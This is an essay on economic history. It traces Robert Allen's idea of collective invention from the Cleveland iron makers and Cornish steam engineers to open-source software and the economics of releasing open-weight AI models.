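# Robert Allen's Collective Invention as a Precedent for Open-Weight AI

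## What did Robert Allen find among the Cleveland iron makers?

In collective invention, competing firms freely disclose the design and performance of their new technology, and each builds on what the others disclose. The economic historian Robert C. Allen named the practice in *Collective invention* (1983), after studying mid-nineteenth-century iron makers in north-east England. Economists later applied the idea to open-source software and, more recently, to artificial intelligence, where some companies give away models that are expensive to train. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic analysis of why companies do this, cites Allen's iron makers as the historical parallel, but notes that the sharers of the past were often small firms with little to spend on research, while large technology companies dominate AI. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of others signed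 a letter in support of open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not sign.

An open-weight model is an AI model with weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) that anyone can download and run. According to Microsoft, users can also inspect and modify such models on their own infrastructure. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. Open-source AI is a stricter standard that requires the developer to release enough code and information about the data, on free terms, for others to study, modify and rebuild the system. In *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), the research institute Ai2 makes a similar distinction between open-weight models and its own "fully open" releases, which include training data and code. Everyday usage is looser.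 *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studies a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Some users there think a model should be called "open source" only if its code, datasets and weights are all released, while others see little value in publishing source that is so expensive to modify.

Open research norms are the habit of publishing methods and results, so that outsiders can learn how a system works even if they cannot download it. The essay *The American DeepSeek Project* dates the end of that habit in the AI industry to about 2022. The iron makers' sharing was closer to open research than to open weights, because they passed on descriptions and results but a rival still had to build its own furnace.

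### The district and its furnaces

Allen's Cleveland is the iron district around Middlesbrough, not the city in Ohio. Ferdinand Bolckow and John Vaughan founded its modern industry in 1841 and discovered the main vein of local ore in 1850, according to *The basic industries of Great Britain*. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari reports in *Collective Inventions* that the district's iron output grew from 275,000 tons in 1854, or 9 percent of British production, to 2 million tons in 1873, or 30 percent, by which time it was the largest iron-producing district in Britain.

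A blast furnace is a tall shaft that turns iron ore into liquid iron. Workers tip ore, limestone and coke (coal baked to drive off impurities) in at the top, and engines blow air in near the bottom. The coke burns, and the hot gas rises through the descending materials, heating them and removing oxygen from the ore. In a taller shaft, the gas spends longer among the cold materials and gives up more of its heat before it escapes, so the furnace needs less coke. Heating the air before it is blown in saves coke more directly, because the coke then has to supply less heat. The Cleveland makers heated the air cheaply by burning waste gas from the top of the furnace.

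According to Nuvolari's summary of Allen, between about 1850 and 1875 the height of the furnaces increased from 50 to 80 feet and the temperature of the blast from 600 to 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit (roughly 315 to 760 Celsius). Some later retellings wrongly describe the taller furnaces as taller chimneys.

Scientific American's *English Improvements in Smelting Iron Ores* (1869) carried a letter to a trade paper from an ironmaster who had toured the Cleveland works. He came from Wolverhampton, in the rival iron district of Staffordshire. He wrote that six years earlier the Cleveland furnaces had needed 30 to 36 hundredweight (1.5 to 1.8 tons) of coke as fuel for each ton of iron. By the time he wrote, the averages ranged from 28 hundredweight down to 16, so the best furnaces had roughly halved their coke use. He mentions no measurements of his own, and the figure of 16 deserves some caution.

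He also admitted that he could not tell which change was responsible, since the makers had raised their furnaces, widened them and heated the blast at the same time. His clearest evidence on the effect of height came from outside the district. A Mr Horton at Lilleshall, in Shropshire, had made four cold-blast furnaces twenty feet taller without changing their width, and saved seven hundredweight of coke per ton of iron.

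The tallest furnaces the ironmaster reported were 105 feet high, well above the 80 feet at which Nuvolari's account of the increase in height ends. Some builders evidently went higher than the district as a whole, which may not have followed because the extra height was unprofitable. This is only an inference, because the ironmaster gave no separate coke figures for the tallest furnaces.

### How a design passed from firm to firm

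*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) reports that Allen identified four sources of invention in capitalist economies: non-profit institutions such as universities, the research laboratories of private firms, individual inventors, and collective invention. The Cleveland furnaces were a product of collective invention. The iron makers devoted few resources to looking for new knowledge, but they improved their furnaces through incremental innovation, making many small changes to a shared basic design.

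The cycle began when a firm needed a new furnace and built it a little taller than the last good one, or ran it a little hotter. That firm alone bore the risk that the change would raise costs and leave it stuck with an expensive furnace. If costs fell, other firms heard about it, as did people thinking of entering the business. The next firm to build could copy the proven design or push the same change further, and its results also became known. According to Nuvolari's *Open source software development*, Allen documented both builders who commissioned a leading-edge furnace and those who preferred a safe imitation.

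The iron makers shared news through papers at engineering societies, articles in technical journals, plant visits and conversation. The National Archives, under *Dorman Long & Co. Ltd*, lists one such article from about the 1870s, a reprint from the *Journal of the Iron and Steel Institute* in which John Gjers described the Ayresome Iron Works in Middlesbrough and noted the gradual growth of Cleveland's furnaces. Gjers was telling competitors about his own plant, since Grace's Guide, in *Gjers, Mills and Co*, names him as a founder of the company that built the works in 1870.

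The makers did not normally patent these changes, and anyone could use what they learned. Eugene Schneider, an outside observer whom Nuvolari quotes, told a parliamentary committee on the patent laws in 1871 that he had found in Middlesbrough "everybody telling his neighbour, everybody telling any stranger" what succeeded. Schneider was arguing that secretive and patent-minded districts fall behind, but the experience of the visitor from Wolverhampton supports his account. The visitor went home to a competing district with furnace dimensions, coke figures and even the recipe for the plaster that kept the blast pipes hot.

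Eric von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, doubts that the Cleveland iron makers shared everything openly. Allen inferred free access from what people published and presented. Von Hippel had found engineers at American steel mills privately trading know-how with those who could return the favour, and he suspects that the Cleveland men did the same. They could have kept valuable details out of print until the details had lost their value, and the written record would look much as it does. The Wolverhampton letter is slight evidence against him, since it shows fairly current figures reaching a stranger and then the press, but whoever showed the stranger round could still have withheld other details.

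### Why they told their rivals

Allen called the behaviour "extremely puzzling". In a competitive industry, a firm that reveals a cheaper method helps its rivals cut their costs, which lowers the price of iron and the firm's own income.

Firms shared their results partly because no theory could predict how a new furnace design would perform, so engineers reasoned from the furnaces that already existed. In the Wolverhampton letter, for example, some Staffordshire men objected that their coal was too weak to bear a taller column of material. The writer disagreed and wanted one experimental furnace built to settle the question for every coal in the district. Each firm's results were evidence for all the others, and a firm that shared its own could expect to learn something useful before it next had to build.

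Secrecy would also have been expensive, and probably futile. Von Hippel (2005), in *Democratizing Innovation*, quotes Allen's observation that contractors knew the designs because they did the construction, and that the consulting engineers who often drew up the designs moved from firm to firm. A summary of Allen's paper on the blog Cogwheels, *Collective invention* (2004), adds that rivals could easily bribe badly paid workmen, and that firms could not patent the changes because they were too small to qualify as novel. Firms therefore gave up little by sharing improvements they could neither patent nor hide.

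Disclosure helped engineers' careers, because a furnace known to run well advertised the man who had designed it. Managers had professional ambitions too, and firms competed over size and output, which they could do only if others knew their results. Allen accepted that this kind of disclosure might reduce the firm's profits, so these motives explain why information got out but not whether the owners were wise to allow it.

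His argument about ore is the one that explains how disclosure was profitable for the owners themselves. Nuvolari notes that most of them also owned iron mines in the district or held the rights to work them. Economists call such a holding a complementary asset, meaning one that gains value when the shared technology improves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ton of iron sells for 50 shillings and everything except the ore costs 35, so a maker can afford to pay up to 15 shillings for the ore that goes into it. If better furnaces across the district bring the other costs down to 30, makers competing for ore will bid its price up towards 20 shillings, and the mine owner collects the difference whoever designed the furnaces. One excellent furnace hardly affects the price of ore, so the mine owner has a reason to help his neighbours build well too.

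For this to work, Allen explained, the improvements had to suit local circumstances, such as the chemistry of Cleveland ore, so that other districts could not simply adopt them. Cleveland also had to be a small enough part of the world industry that its extra output did not lower the price of iron.

Both conditions look weaker by the end of the period than at the start. Cleveland could probably take the price as given when it had 9 percent of British production, but that is harder to believe at 30 percent, even in a world market. The other condition was that the lessons stay in Cleveland, and the Wolverhampton ironmaster plainly expected them to spread. Taller furnaces had already saved coke in Shropshire, and he reckoned that saving five hundredweight of coal a ton would be worth £780 a year on each Staffordshire furnace. The ore motive may well have been real, but it seems unlikely to fully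 explain twenty-five years of sharing.

### Invention at the pace of building

The Cleveland firms had no research budgets. To find out whether a taller furnace worked, somebody had to build one at full size and make iron in it. Firms did that when they needed a new furnace anyway, so invention was a by-product of investment. Suppose, for illustration, that ten firms each build one furnace every five years. A firm that relies on its own experience learns from one trial in that time. If all ten report their results, each learns from ten trials without anyone spending more.

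Progress therefore depended on growth. Cleveland's output rose more than sevenfold between 1854 and 1873, which required new furnaces, and each new furnace was a chance to try something different. If building had stopped, the firms would soon have had no new results to share, however willing they were to share them. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because better furnaces made iron cheaper to produce and so encouraged more building.

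Allen went on to make a much larger claim. He reasoned that before companies had laboratories, invention in many industries probably came out of ordinary investment in the same way, and that under nineteenth-century conditions collective invention was "probably the most important source of inventions". Bessen and Nuvolari are sympathetic to Allen, and in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (2019) they offer their own account of why sharing need not destroy profits, but they treat this larger claim as speculation. They add that most of the episodes historians have found were limited in time and place. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Nuvolari quotes, is more skeptical. He counts three reasonably well-documented successes (Cleveland, the English clock and instrument makers, and the Cornish steam-engine builders) and regards the practice as fragile and short-lived. Nuvolari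 replies that more cases turn up when historians look for them, and that even a rare practice matters if it produced better steam engines and cheaper iron.

We cannot decide between them from Cleveland alone. It is good evidence that rivals can disclose their designs for a quarter of a century while their industry booms, but a single case can't show how common that was. It is also hard to tell how much of the boom to credit to the sharing. Schneider attributed the district's success to its liberal spirit, while the visitor from Wolverhampton noticed that raw ironstone delivered to the Cleveland kilns cost 3 shillings to 5 shillings and sixpence a ton, when his own district paid 17 or 18 shillings.

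## What do later cases show about why rivals share and when they stop?

Cornwall, in south-west England, is a better test of sharing than Cleveland because its engineers worked first under a strict patent and then under open publication. Cornish sharing began in 1811, four decades before Cleveland's, but it counts as a later case because historians recognised it after Allen named the practice.

### The Cornish pumping engine

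Steam engines pumped water out of Cornwall's copper and tin mines. Coal came by sea from Wales and was expensive, so mine owners judged an engine by its duty, meaning the pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel of coal. Engines of Thomas Newcomen's type, the standard since 1712, reached a duty of 7 to 10 million at best. They wasted coal because they heated and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, a second vessel where the steam could cool while the cylinder stayed hot. His engines reached 18 million and later 26 million.

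Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. Each year they charged each mine one-third of what it saved on coal compared with using a Newcomen engine. According to Nuvolari, the mine investors welcomed these terms at first but later found them oppressive. The biggest payments fell in winter, when there was most water to pump and the mines produced least. Boulton and Watt also refused to license the invention to local engineers who wanted to improve on it. The best known of these engineers, Jonathan Hornblower, had developed an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders in turn. In 1799 the courts upheld Watt's patent against another local builder, Edward Bull, and the owners of unlicensed engines settled.

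Watt's patent expired in 1800, and Cornish orders to Boulton and Watt stopped. For about eleven years, mine investors enjoyed their savings but neglected their engines, which did not improve. In 1811 a group of mine managers appointed a respected colleague, Joel Lean, to report monthly on the county's working engines. *Lean's Engine Reporter* gave each engine's main technical features and duty, so the mines could see which designs worked best and engineers had to worry about how they ranked publicly. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine at the Wheal Prosper mine. He did not patent it, and its layout soon became the basic Cornish design.

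William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, estimated that average duty had risen from 28 million to above 50 million since 1821, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. He wrote that the changes had come too gradually for anyone to say easily who had made them.

Nuvolari describes how engineers used the figures to find the best cylinder size. In 1839 the Lean family sorted the engines by cylinder diameter and found that duty rose with diameter up to about 80 inches and then fell. Twenty years later the engineer James Sims recommended 85 inches as the ideal, and two engines for any job that needed more power. Engineers could not have worked this out from the theory of the time. Nuvolari recounts in *Data for engineering design* that in 1838 a critic named G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed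 a duty of 44 million, but by Pole's figures the best Cornish engines had already passed that limit in 1821.

The *Reporter* left out some things that mattered a good deal, such as boiler pressure, and engineers passed these on through visits and letters.

The mine owners, known as adventurers, often held shares in several mines at once, so they cared about the average performance of engines in the district as well as that of their own. Their motive was much like that of the Cleveland ironmasters with their ore. Mine managers hired engineers job by job, and a high published duty won an engineer more work. This competition for work also strained the arrangement. In the 1840s William West, one of the busiest engineers, complained that the *Reporter* understated his engines' performance, and in 1847 he moved all of them to a competing monthly, which ran for eleven years. The *Reporter* survived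 until 1904, but the rapid gains in duty had ended by about 1846.

### What the timing can and cannot prove

Cornwall accounted for 9.38 percent of British steam-engine patents up to 1812, more than any area except London, but only 0.89 percent from 1813 to 1852, when its engineers led the field. Nuvolari interprets the drop as a sign that the Cornish engineering community had come to prefer open disclosure. But the number of Cornish patents fell only from 12 to 9, while the national total rose from 128 to 1,007. Cornwall's share therefore fell mainly because its engineers did not join the national increase in patenting.

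The experience of individual inventors is better evidence of Cornish attitudes to patents. Arthur Woolf returned to Cornwall in 1812 with a patented engine and asked for a royalty like Watt's. Most mines did not install one until his patent ran out in 1818. In 1823 he invented a valve that made engines much easier to operate, and did not patent it. Sims patented an engine in 1841. Although it achieved the second-best duty in the *Reporter*, other engineers avoided it, so their dislike of patents led them to pass up an efficient design.

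FEE's *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* (2008), an article from an American free-market foundation, draws a much stronger conclusion from the dates and calls Cornwall a natural experiment. It divides the total rise in duty by the number of years to get annual growth of 3.8 percent from 1772 to 1813 and 8.5 percent from 1814 to 1852. The compound rates are about 2.3 and 3.9 percent, which is still a clear acceleration. However, much of the later gain came in a single jump, from 26 to 55 million, when the high-pressure engine arrived. After that, duty took 38 years to double, a rate of less than 2 percent a year. The case for an acceleration therefore depends on whether the new openness can be credited with Trevithick's engine, which he built only a year after the *Reporter* began.

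The same article puts the record at 26 million from 1792 until 1814. Fourteen of those 22 years came after the patent had expired, so removing the patent was not enough to restart progress. The *Reporter* may have restarted it, but copper mining was also expanding from the 1810s, and mines that needed new engines had more chances to try new designs. The high price of coal mattered too. Lancashire's mill owners could read about the Cornish results, but most kept Watt's low-pressure engines until at least the late 1840s.

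Whether Watt's patent held back steam power in general is a separate dispute. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine blamed it for delaying the industrial revolution by as much as two decades. In their account in Mises Daily, Watt used the patent to block high-pressure steam, and fuel efficiency hardly changed until the patent expired. Selgin and Turner (2006), in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist*, replied that this distorts the historical record. Their *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011) agrees that high-pressure steam developed only after 1800, but attributes the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. It adds that the patent may even have hastened the high-pressure engine, because Trevithick was looking for a way round it.

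The economist Dick Langlois (2010), in *Intellectual Steam*, sides with Selgin and Turner on Watt but shares the general suspicion of broad patents. He cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine. If steam mattered so little by then, Watt's patent can hardly have held up the whole industrial revolution. The estimate does not measure what better engines might have added.

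Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, uses new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license. That is hard to reconcile with the refusals Nuvolari describes, unless the partners were happy to take royalties from mines but not to help rival designers. The damage in Hornblower's case is also uncertain, since his finished engine performed about as well as a good Watt engine. The patent probably discouraged some Cornish engineers, but the claim of a two-decade delay looks wrong. Either way, the adventurers resented the royalties, which helps explain why they later favoured unpatented engines.

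### When sharing costs nothing

Bessen and Nuvolari argue that innovators need not lose their rent, the profit above the normal return on capital, by sharing a new technology while the costlier one it will replace is still in use. As long as the new producers cannot supply the whole market during this period of coexistence, buyers still need the old producers, so the price has to stay high enough to keep them working. Economists usually assume instead that imitators expand output until the price falls to cost, which eliminates the rent. Most explanations of sharing look for a benefit large enough to outweigh that loss.

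Suppose the running cost of a unit is 10 with the old technology and 6 with the new one, and capital costs another 1 a unit. The old producers have already paid for their equipment, so they keep producing as long as the price covers their running cost of 10. At that price, a firm with the new technology earns a rent of 3 a unit. One such firm then finds an improvement that cuts its running cost to 4, which raises its rent to 5. If it shares the improvement with a rival, the rival's costs fall too, but the rival was already producing at full capacity. Output therefore does not change, the price stays at 10, and the innovator still earns 5 a unit.

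Once the new technology has replaced the old and firms can expand freely, competition brings the price down to 7, which is the running cost of 6 plus 1 for capital. A firm that keeps the improvement to itself earns a rent of 2 a unit. If it shares the improvement, competition from its rivals lowers the price to 5 and the rent disappears.

This result assumes that markets are competitive, so no single firm can move the price. It also assumes that something limits both the entry of new firms and the growth of existing ones, which would otherwise flood the market. Finally, switching has to be costly for the old producers, or they would convert.

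Even then, the model shows only that sharing does no harm. A firm still needs a reason to share, such as those Allen found in Cleveland, and a reason not to sell the improvement instead. In the example, the innovator could patent it and license it to the rival for 1 a unit, splitting the saving of 2 between them, and would earn more than by giving it away. Bessen and Nuvolari's argument therefore depends on licensing being expensive or awkward. That is plausible when firms expect to make a long series of small improvements and would have to value and negotiate each one.

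Firms have more reason to patent once the new technology has replaced the old one. If the two firms in the example make 100 units each, the licence brings in 100 while the technologies coexist. After replacement, an owner that could supply the whole market would earn 2 per unit on more than 200 units, so the patent would be worth more than 400. The prediction, for looms and AI models alike, is that firms will share while a costlier alternative sets the price and turn to secrecy or lawsuits once it is gone.

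I think the model's weakest point is that it treats the limit on capacity as fixed. In two of the three cases that Bessen and Nuvolari examine, the scarce resource was people who understood the technology. Firms that share know-how train more of those people, so the limit disappears sooner. A single firm might reasonably ignore its small contribution to this, but together the firms were removing the limit that protected them.

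### Power looms and steel rails

American power weaving fits the model best. William Gilmour, a mechanic who had worked with textile machinery in Scotland, had a power loom running in Rhode Island in 1817. He did not patent it, and he let another mechanic have the drawings for $10. Gilmour himself could not get the loom to work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how, and for years too few people had that kind of skill to build an industry from drawings alone. Meanwhile, cloth from power looms competed with handwoven cloth and heavily tariffed British cloth, both of which cost more.

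Weaving a yard of coarse cloth took 39.6 minutes on a handloom and 8.3 minutes on a power loom in 1835, a drop of 79 percent. Part of that gain came from the original British invention, so the 48 percent fall from 15.9 minutes in 1819 is a fairer measure of what the Americans added. The mills paid yearly dividends of 8 to 27.5 percent of capital between 1817 and 1826, and of 5 to 13.8 percent over the following decade.

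Patents brought in little by comparison. The Boston Manufacturing Company, which had patented an earlier loom, charged a one-time license fee of $15 per loom. A loom in its own mill earned over $200 a year, so the fee was less than 1 percent of a loom's expected lifetime earnings. The company's chief mechanic stopped patenting after 1821, and his later inventions spread quickly. But in 1823 the company stopped selling machinery to most outsiders, because it made more money equipping its own mills and those of related firms. One of its founders had earlier proposed to another mill that each copy the other's machines. This offer looks more like the private trading von Hippel described than like open disclosure.

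By 1833 power looms had driven out handlooms and British imports of coarse cloth. Bessen and Nuvolari find a sharp rise in loom patents that year, and inventors patented all the significant weaving inventions of the 1840s and 1850s. Manufacturers still talked at trade meetings but no longer gave away their designs.

Steel is a less clear case of collective invention, because American mills shared knowledge within a group that charged a fee and required a contract. Henry Bessemer's process made steel cheaply by blowing air through molten iron, and the mills used it to make railway rails. Two groups held American patents that blocked each other, so they pooled them in 1866. A new mill paid the pool $5,000 and a royalty of about $5 a ton. In return, it received plans for a plant and could send two people to train at the works in Troy, New York, but it had to open its own plant to the pool. The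 leading engineers met often, and one of them, John Fritz, remembered them as "a band of loving brothers".

Between 1867 and 1877 the price of a ton of steel rail, less the cost of the pig iron in it, fell from $122 to $27, or 78 percent. Some of the fall may reflect thinner margins rather than better methods. If the mills earned an average margin of 10 percent on sales, payments on the original patents came to less than 3 percent of their profits. Profits are harder to establish for the years before 1877, when sharing largely ended. The Edgar Thomson works earned 20 to 30 percent on its capital from 1876 to 1878 and 130 percent in 1881. The Pennsylvania Steel Company began production in 1867 and paid no dividend until 1873.

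In 1877 the mills formed a new pool and reserved its patents for firms already making Bessemer steel. American steel then had 57 percent of the rail market, so the mills imposed this restriction well before iron rails had disappeared. The model predicts that patents should have become much more valuable afterwards, but they did not. Several new firms entered the industry anyway, and the established ones turned to mergers, which ended in the creation of U.S. Steel. The date when sharing ended is also open to question, because Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* dates the American steel episode from 1866 to 1885. If the engineers kept sharing that long, they continued after steel had almost entirely replaced iron, which happened by 1884.

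Bessen and Nuvolari also apply the model to Cornwall, where the number of good mining sites partly limited expansion. Cornish mines could produce copper for well below the world price, and some made fortunes. Dolcoath, which reported its engines more than any other mine in their table, paid out nearly £20 for every pound invested. Cook's Kitchen also reported its engines but returned only about 16 percent of the money put into it, so good ore probably mattered more than good pumping. Cornwall fits the model awkwardly because it produced about 70 percent of the world's copper in the 1810s and must have influenced the price. Its sharing also faded, rather than ending in a rush to patent, as cheaper mines opened abroad and Cornwall's share of world copper fell to 10 percent in the 1860s and 3 percent in the 1870s.

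In all three cases intense sharing was temporary, lasting about one decade in steel, less than two in weaving and perhaps six in Cornwall. Bessen and Nuvolari attribute this to the old and new technologies coexisting only temporarily, and the weaving evidence supports them well. But they chose three episodes in which they already knew that firms had shared, so their study cannot show how common sharing was or how often firms in the same position kept quiet. Old and new technologies overlap in most industries, as they point out, but sharing on the Cornish scale seems to have been much rarer. People proposed an engine reporter for the textile districts several times, without success. When steam users in Manchester set up an association on the Cornish model in 1855, its reports identified firms only by number, and few joined.

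## Who has compared open software and open-weight AI with collective invention?

In the early 2000s, economists began to compare open-source software with Allen's iron makers. Open-source programs come with their source code, the human-readable instructions behind them, so users can change the programs as well as run them. Economists saw a familiar puzzle in companies and volunteers giving away work that they could apparently have sold. Nuvolari worked out the comparison in detail in 2005 and credited earlier economists with suggesting it.

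### Linux and the blast furnace

Nuvolari's main example was Linux, a free operating system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991. Nobody can fully predict how the parts of a large program will interact, so programmers find many of its faults only by using it, much as iron makers had to build a furnace to learn how well it ran. Torvalds issued odd-numbered versions of Linux with the newest features and even-numbered versions that users had already tested. Nuvolari compared choosing between them to an iron maker's choice between trying a risky new furnace design and copying a proven one.

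He also finds a parallel in reputation, since open-source projects keep a credit file listing who contributed what, and *Lean's Engine Reporter* did the same for Cornish engineers. He compares the mine owners with companies such as Red Hat, which sold tested copies of Linux with technical support. Red Hat gained when anyone improved Linux, as a Cleveland mine owner gained when a neighbour built a better furnace.

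The comparison with the mine owners is the loosest. Any company can sell support for Linux, and Red Hat had nothing comparable to a local ore field that would keep the gains from its rivals. Nuvolari also stretched Allen's definition to include independent developers as well as rival firms. A volunteer with no product to sell loses much less by sharing than an iron maker could have lost.

Nuvolari repeats the programmer Eric Raymond's point that volunteers can test and improve a program together, but somebody must first give them one that runs.

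### Licences and motives

The management scholars Margit Osterloh and Sandra Rota question the comparison in *Open Source Software Development – Just Another Case of Collective Invention?*, which they circulated in 2005 and published in the journal Research Policy in 2007. They argue that in earlier episodes of collective invention, sharing usually stopped once an industry had settled on a dominant design, the basic layout that most producers adopt. Until then, firms have much to learn from one another and few sales to lose. Afterwards they compete on refinements and keep them secret.

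One of their examples is the Homebrew Computer Club, which hobbyists formed at Stanford in 1975. Steve Wozniak shared the plans for his first Apple computer there. When members began selling computers, they had secrets to keep, so they stopped coming, and the club disbanded in 1986.

Unix, the operating system that Linux imitates, seemed to be going the same way. AT&T had shared the source code with universities and companies, whose programmers improved it. In 1983 AT&T merged several versions into a commercial one, which it sold at $50,000 a licence without the source code. Richard Stallman, a programmer who had worked at MIT, responded by starting a free replacement and writing a licence to stop the same thing happening to it. Under this "copyleft" licence, anyone may change the code, but whoever distributes a changed version must do so on the same terms. Torvalds adopted the licence for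 Linux. Other open-source licences, such as Apache's, let programmers keep their changes private.

Osterloh and Rota think copyleft protects sharing against what they call a "golden opportunity", an improvement so valuable that its inventor would rather sell it than share it. But somebody has to spend time and effort enforcing the rules, and everyone else benefits. They think motives other than profit matter most here, because people who believe in sharing will enforce the rules unpaid. For example, KDE, a desktop for Linux, relied on a component that did not meet open-source terms. Many Linux programmers refused to endorse KDE, and some started a rival called GNOME. Trolltech, which owned the component, reluctantly changed the component's licence.

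This account of licences is more convincing than the history presented with it. A dominant design evidently does not end sharing by itself. Cornish engineers settled on Trevithick's basic layout soon after 1812 and went on publishing their results for decades, and the Cleveland makers were sharing small changes to a design they already had in common. Osterloh and Rota also concede that they have no evidence about motives in the older cases, so Cornish engineers may have been as enthusiastic as Linux programmers.

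### Habibi's application to language models

Few writers have explicitly applied Allen's idea to AI. The clearest example is the economist Mahyar Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs*, which gives the comparison only one paragraph. Habibi sees trial and error as the similarity, since developers of language models learn more when they can see one another's experimental results.

He argues that large technology companies now share, where small firms once did, because language models have so many uses that even a large company can pursue only some of them, which leaves outsiders plenty to contribute. To measure this, he looked at American patent applications that involve language generation and counted the technical categories they covered. Microsoft's applications covered 12 percent of those categories, and those of IBM, which filed the most, covered about 25 percent. Patent categories are a rough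 stand-in for commercial uses, but the figures suggest that no company was close to covering the field.

Habibi then measured how far each of 86 models was ahead of the best open model of its time on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. A lead of 10 points out of 100 was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 points less likely than others to release a model openly. Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, which made them about as open as the non-profits, other things being equal. That last estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range of roughly 3 to 39 points. All of these figures are correlations, and some of the underlying scores are estimates.

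Habibi tested whether a release speeds up research by studying LLaMA, the language model that Meta made available to researchers in February 2023. He compared the weekly activity of two groups on the code-sharing site GitHub: about 6,400 people who had worked on language-model papers and about 4,800 programmers on popular projects outside AI. After the release, the researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 percent relative to the programmers', depending on the method. LLaMA probably did not cause all of this rise, because the researchers' activity had already been growing somewhat faster before the release, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks after it. When Habibi ended the comparison before GPT-4 came out, the rise was 34 to 62 percent.

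After the release, academics clearly contributed more code to public projects, but the increase among industry researchers was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A Cleveland iron maker who shared his results could expect to hear his rivals' results in return, whereas Meta seems to have received mostly the public work of academics, at least in the first few months.

### The inverted U

In Habibi's theory, a firm that releases its model gives up immediate income for faster progress. If the firm releases a model of quality q, its quality in the next period is q + ψK + φL, where K is the computing power the firm spends on its own applications, L is what outsiders spend on theirs, and ψ and φ measure how much each kind of use improves the model. If the firm keeps the model closed, quality grows only to q + ψK, but the firm can charge outsiders for access. Outsiders who will not pay use the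 best free model and improve it instead. The larger a firm's lead over the free model, the more it can charge, so a firm with a large lead stays closed and a firm with a small lead does better to release.

A firm's willingness to release its model also depends on its size, which Habibi defines as its share of all the applications that could use the model. A firm with 1 percent of them would get help from nearly everyone else, but it could use the improved model in very few places and would give up fees from all the other applications. A firm with 90 percent could use a better model widely, but the outsiders who might improve it run only the remaining 10 percent. Willingness to release is therefore highest at intermediate sizes, and a graph of it against size forms an inverted U.

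Habibi predicted this curve by solving the model numerically with illustrative values that he warns readers not to take literally. His data on actual releases do not test most of it. They separate three large companies from everyone else, so they cannot show whether willingness falls again among the very largest.

### Small developers since 2025

Events soon cast doubt on the lower end of the curve. In the same week that Habibi dated his paper, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek gave away a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, as Goldman (2025) reported in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives a timeline of key open-weight releases. Of the eight from 2023 and 2024, Meta made four, and Mistral and DeepSeek made two each. Of the ten since January 2025, eight came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax, and none from Google,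 Meta or Microsoft.

One researcher's list of key models is selective, but *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also reports that since 2023 the number of open-weight developers has grown faster than the number of closed developers. The four Chinese companies surely own a small share of the world's possible AI applications, so by Habibi's reasoning they should have kept their models closed and charged for them.

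Habibi also expected that only larger firms would keep developing new models once good free ones existed, because he assumed that a worthwhile new model costs more to develop as the best free one improves. But the start-ups kept developing new models too. DeepSeek said its model had cost far less to develop than the leading ones, which, if true, would help explain why the start-ups continued.

The theory probably went wrong because of two simplifications. First, it assumes that a firm earns nothing from access to a model after releasing it. The developer can still charge customers who would rather not run the model themselves, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the prices of open and closed models on that basis. Second, the theory includes only one closed model competing with one free model. A start-up in 2025 faced several strong closed competitors and could not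 have charged much for a closed model that was no better than theirs, so it gave up little by releasing its model. Habibi lists competition between developers among the questions his study leaves open.

His prediction about quality leads has held up better. In the 1 September 2026 ranking that Mozilla reproduces, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025 while continuing to sell access to its main GPT models.

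Meta is harder to classify. According to a headline cited in a later revision of *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), the company abandoned open Llama in April 2026 for a proprietary model called Muse Spark. Lambert's lecture that October lists Muse beside Llama as an open-weight family, so Meta may have changed course again, at least partly. Its share of possible applications is unlikely to have shifted enough in that time to explain either decision. A copyleft licence would not have kept Meta's next model open, because it binds only people who build on released work, and Meta could train a new model from scratch and keep it closed.

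### Looser appeals to open history

Most advocates of open-weight AI draw their historical precedents from software. The industry letter of July 2026, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s and does not mention Allen or collective invention. It comes closest to Allen's idea when it defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as part of "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". But unlike the Cleveland makers, who chose to tell their rivals how their furnaces ran, a company whose closed model is distilled by a competitor has not chosen to share its knowledge.

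DeepSeek's use of other companies' open models is closer to what Allen described. It fine-tuned smaller models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen series, and some observers accused it of free-riding. The Linux Foundation's *DeepSeek Proves It* replies that open source depends on people building on earlier work. DeepSeek also gave its own model away, so others could build on it.

Linux is also the usual precedent in AI policy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) presents the argument that AI should benefit from open release as Linux did. Lawfare warns that the analogy is imperfect because AI differs in its development costs, how much access outsiders really get, and how few companies control it.

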